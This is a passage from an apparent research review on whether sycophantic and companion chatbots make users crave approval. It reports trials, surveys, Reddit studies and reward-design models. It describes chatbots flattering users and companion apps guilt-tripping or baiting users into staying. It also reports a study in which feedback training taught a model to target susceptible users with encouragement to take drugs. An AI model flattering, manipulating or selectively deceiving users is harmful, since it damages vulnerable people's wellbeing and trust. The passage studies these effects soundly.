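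People with the sycophantic version consistently felt more understood than people with the neutral version. They also felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful. Over the three weeks, feeling understood rose slightly in both groups, and more steeply with the sycophantic version. Mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. The researchers describe the sycophantic version's advantage as consistent. If praise quickly lost its effect with repetition, that advantage should have shrunk, as the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions did in the British trial.

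Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot and to people close to them. They still preferred people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks. That looks more like people learning what the chatbot offers than coming to want it more and more, although three weeks may be too short to see sensitization.

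In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

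### Why feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in the other

In the British trial, people felt less understood as the month went on. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 each week, and they fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions. In the American trial, people felt more understood over time, and flattery sped up the increase.

Differences in the chatbots' behavior are a more likely explanation for the disagreement than memory. The increase occurred in the trial where the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, and memory made little difference in the other trial. A relationship-seeking chatbot talks partly about itself, and its stories and claimed feelings may become less convincing with repetition. A sycophantic chatbot affirms the user's reasoning about each new dilemma, so the content of its approval keeps changing.

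The two teams also used different measures of how well understood people felt. Kirk and colleagues combined three weekly ratings: how connected people felt to the AI, how aware it seemed of their thoughts and feelings, and how well it understood them. The combined score could therefore fall if the sense of connection faded as the novelty wore off, even if people felt just as well understood. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation, when the chatbot's reply was fresh in people's minds.

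The conversation topics may also have contributed to the decline. Half of the British participants debated policy with a chatbot that always argued for the proposal, which gave it little chance to understand their lives. But the topics can't fully explain the decline, because it occurred in all conditions.

Flattery can't explain the whole increase in the American trial either, since people also felt more understood by the neutral version. They may have become better at explaining their problems, or GPT-4o may have responded to personal dilemmas better than the older Llama model did. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary flattery and friendliness separately in one trial, using the same model and questions.

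### Why people became less satisfied with each other

The most worrying result of the American trial is that participants who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral version. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

This looks like a contrast effect, with the chatbot raising the standard for other people. People felt 0.56 points less understood by the neutral chatbot than by other people, but only 0.13 points less understood by the sycophantic one. Flattery had no significant effect on how understood people felt by others, so the gap narrowed mainly because they felt more understood by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

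Another of their experiments fits the same explanation. After a single conversation with a chatbot about a personal problem, 592 people rated what it would be like to discuss the problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected that making themselves understood would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

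Participants felt less need to talk to friends and family, so the chatbot seems to have partly replaced other people's approval. If flattery had sensitized them to approval in general, they should have wanted more of it from friends and family. The lower satisfaction is a change in liking rather than wanting, so it is not evidence for or against sensitization.

Contrast fits the results better than Koob's theory does. Both predict less enjoyment of human company, but Koob's theory also predicts lower mood in general, and the three versions had similar effects on participants' emotional wellbeing. Contrast affects only the things people compare with the chatbot.

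A flattering chatbot could also reduce satisfaction by turning users against the people they complain about. The researchers tested this in a further study of 1,099 people. One sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less, though twelve such conversations might.

The evidence for contrast is limited. The difference in satisfaction was only 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure. They compared the sycophantic version with the neutral one, so the difference could mean either that flattery lowered people's satisfaction or that the neutral conversations raised it. The 41% estimate also depends on a correlation. Someone who was already disappointed with her friends might feel, for that reason, that the chatbot understood her almost as well as they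 did.

### Other trials of daily chatbot use

Several other trials tested chatbots over weeks without varying flattery. They are useful mainly because they compared chatbot use with other activities or checked what people did when the trial ended.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Among the 981 who finished, these conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

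People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but lonely people may have had more reason to use it. Dropout is another concern. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 2,539 people joined, which means 61% left before the end. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had only about 109 people, compared with about 400 for each dose in the British trial, so this trial could have missed an effect as small as the British one.

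*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reanalyzes the same trial. In the group assigned personal topics, more than 40% of conversations involved emotional support, a much higher share than in the other groups. The paper concludes that such support shifts people's preferences even if they didn't choose it.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, 14 of 65 people from the Replika group (22%) said they had kept using it after the study, compared with 40 of 65 from the word-game group (62%). By then, 6 people were still using Replika and 26 were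 still playing the games.

This is one of the few results on what people do once nobody pays them to continue, and it is hard to reconcile with a strong craving in typical users. The study didn't test whether people wanted the chatbot after a break, because they could keep using it without stopping. Word games are also a demanding comparison because millions of people play them every day and each puzzle takes only a few minutes. A chatbot could increase wanting in some people and still be used less than Wordle on average.

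The same trial included a rare measure of social craving, asking participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company. After a week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant after three. If Replika had sensitized people to social rewards in general, the gap should have grown. Talking about themselves every day may have reminded people that they wanted company, or the early gap may be due to chance, since the researchers compared several measures at several times.

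Guingrich and Graziano also describe two earlier studies. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, 89 people used chatbots for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to enjoy spending more time with other people. In a study without a comparison group, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. They felt less drawn to it over time, so modern chatbots aren't the only ones that lose their appeal.

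*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that a companion chatbot consistently reduced loneliness over a week. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) followed 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam every day, some texted another first-year student chosen at random, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. In this study, the chatbot relieved loneliness no better than the journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely.

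The largest experiment had the worst results for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that people assigned to the conversations enjoyed them but spent less time with friends and family in person.

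Participants enjoyed the conversations but felt worse over the month. This could suggest an opponent process, but the experiment doesn't show that they felt low between conversations because the pleasure had ended. They may have felt worse because they were seeing less of other people. Fréget told Fortune that conversations with AI might also reinforce grievances or prolong rumination.

If rumination is the cause, the topic may matter more than the AI. The control group in the French experiment had no daily task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of thinking about personal problems every day. In the British trial, where everyone used a chatbot, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. An experiment like the French one could separate the effects of the chatbot and the topic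 by having some people write about their problems in a diary, as Li and colleagues did with their students.

The French and American trials made different comparisons, which may explain why their findings on whether chatbots reduce time with other people seem to conflict. The French researchers compared daily personal conversations with a chatbot to people's usual habits. The American finding that flattery didn't reduce social time came from comparing two groups that both talked to a chatbot, so it doesn't rule out that chatbots take time away from friends whether or not they flatter.

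### How the predictions hold up

The table compares the trials' results with the earlier predictions of sensitization, tolerance and the other accounts.

| Prediction to test | What the trials found | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Liking over time | Kirk and colleagues: engagingness fell for friendly versions and rose for cold ones. Ibrahim and colleagues: mood flat or slightly lower | Prediction-error learning explains both changes in the British trial; habituation explains only the fall |
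| Wanting over time | Kirk and colleagues: distress rose mainly in the last week. Ibrahim and colleagues: preference for AI advice shifted early and held | Learning or ordinary attachment; no clear sign of a later rise |
| Mood on stopping | Sadness about the ending, but no mood ratings in the days after | Can't test for withdrawal |
| Wanting after a month away | Guingrich and Graziano: 22% kept using Replika and 62% the word games, but without an enforced break | Strong craving unlikely in typical users |
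| Response to cues | No results | Untested |
| Steady or uncertain praise | No results | Untested |
| Effect on human approval | Ibrahim and colleagues: slightly lower satisfaction with people, and less need to talk to them | Contrast and substitution |

These trials support the contrast explanation better than the research on social media did, because that research couldn't distinguish contrast from disappointment. The contrast explanation predicted lower satisfaction with people without a general fall in mood. Prediction-error learning also fits the results well, though it doesn't explain why people felt more understood by the sycophantic version as the weeks went by. Guingrich and Graziano treated continued use after the study as a sign of habit, and by that measure Replika was no more habit-forming than the word games. But people can also keep using something because they want or enjoy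 it, so the measure doesn't isolate habit.

The opponent-process account remains possible. People in the British trial rated their mood just before each emotional conversation, but Kirk and colleagues used those ratings only to adjust for differences in mood. Reanalysing them could show whether people arrived feeling worse as the month went on, which is one of the theory's main predictions.

The trials provide little support for sensitization, but they were poorly suited to finding it. Sensitization could affect a small minority of people and hardly change the averages. Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Guingrich and Graziano found that the 31 most psychologically vulnerable people in their Replika group reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47. But nobody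 knows whether any of these traits makes a person more prone to sensitization. A few minutes a day for three or four weeks is also little exposure compared with the hours some people spend talking to companion chatbots.

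## Heavy users and companion apps

Short trials could miss a vulnerable minority, so researchers may learn more from people who already spend hours with chatbots. But these people chose to use chatbots that much. A lonely heavy user may have become lonely by talking to a chatbot instead of friends, or may have turned to the chatbot because he was already lonely.

### How emotional use is distributed

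The OpenAI and MIT researchers who ran the 28-day trial described earlier also studied people who were using ChatGPT of their own accord. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* followed "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, over about three months. The group included anyone who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on any single day. To protect users' privacy, a language model checked the conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as affection toward the chatbot or reliance on it for validation.

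Among the roughly 6,000 of these power users who spoke mainly English, most people still showed most of the signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for affection and the top tenth for reliance may be partly different people.

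The researchers also fitted a straight line to emotional use over time for each person with at least 14 days of data. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed increasing signs of emotional use. Sensitization predicts a rising minority like this, but random day-to-day variation would also make some lines rise and others fall, even if nobody's habits changed. A breakup or a bereavement could also make someone's conversations more emotional, and the researchers knew too little about users' lives to rule this out.

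The falling lines are hard to interpret too. People joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use, when they may have been upset, so some of the decline could be a return to normal.

In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users differed only slightly from a random sample of other voice users, so heavy use is a poor predictor of emotional attachment. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of each group saw it as a friend.

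### Companion users and well-being

Emotional use is much more common on apps that people use for company. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. On this app, people talk to user-created characters, such as fictional heroes or romantic partners. Participants answered six questions about their life satisfaction, moods, loneliness, social support and sense of belonging, and 237 also donated chat histories.

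11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the one they used most. People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users. Overall, however, more intense use was associated with higher well-being.

The researchers report that the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger in intense users. Among people who mainly used chatbots for other purposes, more intense use went with higher well-being, with a slope of 0.30. Among companionship users, the slope was about zero (0.30 − 0.31). The estimates suggest that intense companionship users were about as well off as light ones, but lacked the higher well-being of other intense users.

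The intensity score also combines how much time people spent with the chatbots, how emotionally connected they felt to them, and how much the chatbots had become part of their routines. Someone could score high because they wanted the chatbot or because they enjoyed it, so the score can't show whether people wanted it more than they enjoyed it.

People who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that use may reinforce itself, as sensitization would predict. But the survey included only current users, not people who had tired of the app and left, so the longest-standing users would be the keenest even if nobody's interest had grown.

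The survey measured each person once, so it can't show that companionship use lowered anyone's well-being. People who already feel bad may look for companionship from chatbots. Stanford HAI announced the study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which goes further than this evidence.

Following people over time helps, and at least one study has done so. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use may have made them lonelier. If both are true, a user could come to rely on a chatbot more and more because he is getting lonelier, without becoming sensitized.

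### What Replika users wrote before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for changes over time in what people wrote on Reddit. They identified 3,451 Replika users from phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything those users posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with similar Reddit users who discussed other chatbots, discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, or didn't discuss AI assistants at all.

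The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the Replika users. Suppose posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among the others. The estimated effect would be 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a pandemic, but not of things that happened only to people who took up Replika.

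Replika users came to write more about other people and expressed more grief, but they also used more language suggesting loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Yuan and colleagues matched users on their earlier writing, which makes it less likely that the Replika users were simply more troubled to begin with. But this matching can't control for a sudden change in someone's life. If a man's wife left him in March and he joined a Replika forum in April, his posts would become lonelier whether or not Replika harmed him.

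The starting date is also doubtful, because a person's first post in a Replika forum may come months after they start using the app. They may post for the first time because something has gone wrong with the app. The researchers selected people who had posted between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that includes Replika's unpopular removal of erotic roleplay. Some of the grief may therefore come from losing features of the chatbot rather than from using it.

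The software that detected loneliness looked for words and phrases typical of a forum for lonely people. A user who wrote that Replika had eased his loneliness might use many of the same words as someone who was getting lonelier.

The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, and one described use that resembles dependence. She felt that Replika was enough and no longer saw the need for friends. She had tried to put people first, but said, "I end up just being in bed alone," chatting with Replika. Her account fits replacing friends with a chatbot better than it fits a general craving for approval.

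### People who call themselves addicted

Shen and colleagues also recorded the addiction symptoms described in their 334 Reddit posts and comments, drawing on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioral addiction. Of the 334 entries, 197 described at least one symptom.

| Component | Meaning | Share of the 197 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates thoughts and behavior | 55.3% |
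| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32.0% |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 22.8% |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when unable to do it | 19.3% |
| Mood modification | It produces a thrill or changes mood | 14.2% |
| Tolerance | More is needed for the same effect | Not observed in the usual sense |

These percentages can't show how common the symptoms are among chatbot users, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction and kept only those whose writers said they had a problem. A thousand such posts could come from a population of a million users or a hundred million. The percentages also can't show how common the symptoms are among addicted users, because someone who has deleted an app five times is probably more likely to post about it than someone who stays up too late using it.

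The accounts are more useful for showing what the problem is like. One user kept deleting a chatbot app and downloading it again. Nothing else excited him, and chatting was the only thing that relieved his stress. This suggests both positive and negative reinforcement. But relapse could result from sensitization, habit or persistent loneliness. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how long people had stayed away before relapsing and what triggered the relapse.

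The lack of tolerance counts slightly against an opponent process, in which the pleasure shrinks with use. Shen and colleagues suggest that tolerance could take another form with chatbots, because users opened more conversations at once or relied on chatbots for more kinds of support. That definition seems too broad. Someone who starts using a chatbot for help with cooking as well as loneliness is using it more widely, but that doesn't suggest its effect on her has weakened.

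Few of the accounts clearly describe a craving for approval. In one, a user with low self-esteem got "hooked on the false sense of validation" and enjoyed endless compliments. Of the 224 entries that the researchers could assign to a type, 125 mainly involved fictional worlds, 86 involved companionship and 13 involved a compulsive search for information. People who had been immersed in stories often found that writing, drawing, gaming or another hobby helped. Drawing by themselves seems unlikely to have helped if they had mainly craved approval.

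*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) applies the same six components to 318 posts about Character.AI. Conflict was the most common. Only five posts (1.6%) described needing more time or deeper engagement to stay satisfied, and 15 (4.7%) described a relapse. Another 16 described "withdrawal from hobbies", which means giving up hobbies, not feeling bad after stopping. Counting this as a withdrawal symptom would exaggerate the resemblance to drug addiction.

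Definitions also vary between studies. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, replaces tolerance with "attachment to chatbot", which it defines as use that escalates over time. A count based on this definition can't distinguish tolerance from sensitization or growing fondness.

### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Companies occasionally withdraw a chatbot that people are attached to. This creates a natural experiment because the company decides when users stop. Even users with strong cravings, who could drop out of most studies of quitting, lose access to the chatbot.

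Replika's makers marketed it as an AI friend, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that about half of its users designated it as their romantic partner. In 2023 the company removed erotic roleplay from the app without warning, and users described distress like that at the end of a human relationship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes a case study in which some users regarded the change as their companion's death.

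ChatGPT users had a similar reaction to losing GPT-4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after an outcry. In early 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o that February. Under the hashtag #keep4o, users described the model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold" and "robotic".

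This distress could be withdrawal, grief or frustration at losing a useful product. Each would lead to somewhat different behavior:

| Explanation | What the user misses | Would a similar chatbot help? | How long the distress should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Regular comfort or approval | Yes, quickly | Days or weeks |
| Grief | One particular companion | Not much at first | Possibly months |
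| Loss of a product | Something the chatbot did well | Yes, if it worked as well | Until the user finds a replacement |

Withdrawal alone doesn't explain well why people asked for the old version back, because they could still talk to a chatbot. Replika continued to operate, and ChatGPT offered a newer model. Grief explains why they cared so much about a particular version. But if the new version was less affectionate, users lost part of their usual reward, and some may have felt something like withdrawal as well as grief.

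*Empathy Is Not What Changed* argues that research on attachment supports reading the #keep4o campaign as grief rather than as a rational judgment about lost capability. The two are hard to separate here, because for someone who used GPT-4o in place of a therapist, its warmth was one of its capabilities, just as a model's ability to write good code is for a programmer.

OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back also doesn't show which of the three kinds of distress users felt, because getting the model back would relieve all of them. Nobody seems to have measured users' moods before and after a removal. The evidence comes mostly from people upset enough to post, and it doesn't include a count of those who switched models and forgot about it.

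Grief on this scale shows that some users were strongly attached, but it doesn't show that their desire for the chatbot had grown over time. An earlier study of 582 Reddit posts, by Laestadius and colleagues, suggests another reason people return to a companion. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough*, many Replika users felt the chatbot had needs and emotions of its own that they had to look after. A user who opens the app so that his companion won't be lonely is acting from duty and may get little pleasure or approval from it.

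### Messages that discourage people from leaving

Some companion apps encourage this sense of duty. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye.

On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies included an attempt to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental wellness, produced no such replies. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

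The researchers then tested whether such messages keep people in the conversation. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a friendly farewell from the chatbot, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Messages that used guilt, neediness or imaginary force kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

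People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more. A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared only the "one more thing" message with an ordinary goodbye. People who received the message rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who got the goodbye. But both groups gave about the same rating, 56 to 58, when asked whether continuing would be fun or pleasant. Talking for 15 minutes beforehand instead of 5 made no difference, so the message's effect didn't depend on a relationship built up over a longer conversation.

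Most of the people who stayed longer were not acting on a strong desire to continue, although they stayed without expecting to enjoy it more, which may look like wanting without liking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and much of the extra engagement in them consisted of attempts to leave. In 75% of the conversations, people said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied out of politeness. One person answered a needy chatbot with "You take care of yourself too." Others were annoyed and wanted to tell the chatbot so.

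The "one more thing" message worked differently, because everyone in that group who kept talking showed curiosity. That curiosity could end as soon as they found out what was coming. Each person took part once and was paid for a required conversation, so the experiments can't show whether repeated hooks would make people want the chatbot more. Repeated hooks could also make people want it less. When another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, the needy and forceful messages made them more inclined to stop using the app, but the curiosity hook did not.

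De Freitas and colleagues mention that companion apps have sessions about as long as those of games but lose many of their users in the long run. An app that made most people crave it should keep more of them.

### Whether chatbot addiction exists

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that research has not established "ChatGPT addiction" and that applying the label would treat ordinary behavior as an illness. They have a strong case against many of the surveys. A student who thinks about ChatGPT often, uses it more each term and would struggle without it could score high on a questionnaire adapted from drug addiction, even if he only has many essays to write.

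Shen and colleagues offer Reddit users' stories as a reply to Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, who ask for evidence of impaired control and harm. The users describe both. One spent whole days writing prompts and reading the results while their schoolwork suffered. Dozens of stories like this strongly suggest that some users have a serious problem.

But the stories don't show that the problem is specific to chatbots. Of the 125 people absorbed in fictional worlds, 22 mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life. Some had done this long before chatbots existed and found that chatbots made it worse. Others described existing problems with pornography. A clinician might help them more by treating the older problem than by diagnosing a new one.

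Both positions can be partly right. Some people have lost control of their chatbot use and want help, which is reason enough to take their symptoms seriously. A diagnosis would need more, including interviews by clinicians, evidence that the impairment lasts, and a reason to think the problem differs from conditions people already had. The largest obstacle is that nobody has a good estimate of how many people are affected.

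### Who may be most at risk

Lonely people are the most obvious candidates for dependence on a companion app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Thirty of them volunteered that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Lonely users may therefore be both the most likely to become dependent on a companion and the ones with the most to gain from it, and taking it away could harm them.

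Loneliness is still a weak predictor of who seeks companionship from chatbots. In the survey by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company, though most isolated users used it mainly for other reasons. The size of a person's social network, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether people used it mainly for company.

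Time spent is a somewhat better warning sign, but it appears late. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, but time on the chatbot explained only about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed. People with less social contact at the start also used the chatbot slightly more, so some of the link may have existed before the trial.

Shen and colleagues cite surveys that link problematic use to low self-esteem, social anxiety and fear of rejection. People with these traits may find approval especially rewarding, which would make them more likely to crave it. But the same traits could lead someone to seek reassurance, and surveys that measure people once can't distinguish that from craving.

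Teenagers are a particular concern because many use companion apps while still learning how friendships work. The evidence on them is among the weakest, since it consists largely of posts by self-described teenagers who say they have a problem. Most trials and surveys of chatbot use recruited only adults, so they can't show whether teenagers respond more strongly to a chatbot's approval.

The people in these groups all use chatbots heavily or report problems with them, but that doesn't mean they become sensitized more easily. The traits that draw someone to a chatbot may differ from those that would make them crave it.

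## What follows for reward design

Nobody can yet predict which users might come to crave a chatbot's approval, so developers can't protect those users separately. But they can change the rewards they train the chatbot on. The easiest signals to collect are ratings and visits, which record what people liked in the moment and what they came back for, but not whether the chatbot did them any good.

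### What ratings and return visits measure

A rating after one conversation mostly captures early liking. In the British trial, people found the friendly versions more engaging at first, but most of that lead disappeared within a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of friendly behavior. Ratings of helpfulness stayed steady, so it matters which question people are asked as well as when they are asked.

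Return visits are closer to a measure of wanting. But the developer's records don't show whether a person who opens a chatbot every day craves it, finds it useful or opens it out of habit.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on similar groups of people, one that flatters its users and one that is candid. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Flattering version | Candid version |
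|---|---|---|
| Average rating after the first session (0–100) | 80 | 72 |
| Users who return on a typical day (out of 100) | 48 | 40 |
| Average rating a month later of how much good it did them (0–100) | 55 | 68 |

If the developer averages the first two rows, the flattering version wins by 64 to 56. It leads by 8 points on each of these early measures but trails by 13 on the late one, the monthly question in the third row. The candid version therefore wins only if the monthly question gets more than 8/(8 + 13), or 38%, of the weight. At a weight of 10% or 20%, the developer would still release the flattering version.

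The monthly ratings could also be too favorable. Users who felt misled and left in the second week are unlikely to answer a survey in the fourth, so the developer would have to seek them out.

### Why engagement can rise while benefit falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its mathematical model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love them or may wish the host would take the bowl away. The model splits the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive "system 1" continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A deliberate "system 2" decides whether to visit at all and, when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1, whether to stay. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the person really wants.

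After each item, there is a chance q that system 2 still wants more and a chance p that system 1 pulls the user on regardless. Each item that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average:

*session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)*

*benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)*

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those he consumed after he had had enough.

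For a chatbot, the items could be exchanges of messages. Suppose a wanted exchange is worth 2, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8. With p at zero, the user has five exchanges and gains 5. If the developer makes the replies harder to leave, so that p rises to 0.8, the session grows to nine exchanges and the benefit falls to 1. If the developer instead makes the replies useful enough that the user wants nine exchanges, the developer sees the same session length, but the benefit is 9.

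If p rises a little further, to five sixths, the session reaches ten exchanges and the benefit falls to zero. At any higher p, the user quits altogether. A developer who watched only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

The platform in this model tries to maximize users' benefit but fails because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want. A well-meaning developer could make the same mistake. Not everything that appeals to system 1 is harmful, however. In another of the model's examples, the more tempting items are also more valuable, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, after which benefit falls.

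In this model, p depends only on the content, so using the platform doesn't change the user. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that models of addiction also have to describe how past consumption affects a person later. If approval sensitized a user, his p would rise even though the chatbot stayed the same. His sessions would grow longer, and a developer comparing two versions would credit whichever one had sensitized people more.

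### When the reward changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change the preferences people use to judge it. The difficulty is deciding which preferences should count.

Suppose a candid session is worth 5 to a user and a flattering one is worth 2. One flattering session changes his taste, so that flattery is then worth 8 to him and candor only 1. The table gives the total value of ten sessions of each kind, depending on when he judges them.

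| Which judgment counts | Ten candid sessions | Ten flattering sessions |
|---|---|---|
| His judgment during each session | 50 | 74 |
| His original judgment | 50 | 20 |
| His judgment at the end | 50 | 80 |

Carroll and colleagues compare recommendation systems that maximize engagement to the first row of the table. They compare standard training on human feedback to the last row, because raters judge an answer after it may already have influenced them.

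The last row is also a problem for delayed ratings. If a month of flattery has made a user like being flattered, he may sincerely say that the month did him good. Relying on his original judgment avoids this but can keep him from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

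Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably prevent harmful influence. In the example, a system that considered only one session would choose candor, which earns 5 compared with 2 for flattery. One that considered three or more would choose flattery, which has earned 18 by the third session, compared with 15 for candor. But a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Flattery resembles clickbait in that people tend to like it at once. A longer horizon would therefore discourage flattery if users grew to resent it, but encourage it if flattery made users want more.

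Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals lets a system influence a user only if he ends up at least as well off as he would be without it, judged by every set of preferences he might come to have. This could prevent a chatbot from cultivating a taste for flattery. But it could also prevent one from helping a withdrawn user become more sociable if he didn't want that at the start, and in some cases it requires the system to do nothing.

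A developer could still reduce the problem by asking users what they want before they start and again a month later. If a user first said he wanted to make his own decisions more confidently, and a month later he is happy with the chatbot but consults it about every email, the conflict between the two answers is a warning.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

An average rating can hide what happens to a small minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can lead a model to target such a minority with harmful behavior.

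The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate its users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background information and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly.

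This kind of targeting can look harmless in a developer's statistics. Suppose encouragement raises approval among the 2% from 40% to 90% and changes nothing for anyone else. Average approval rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement.

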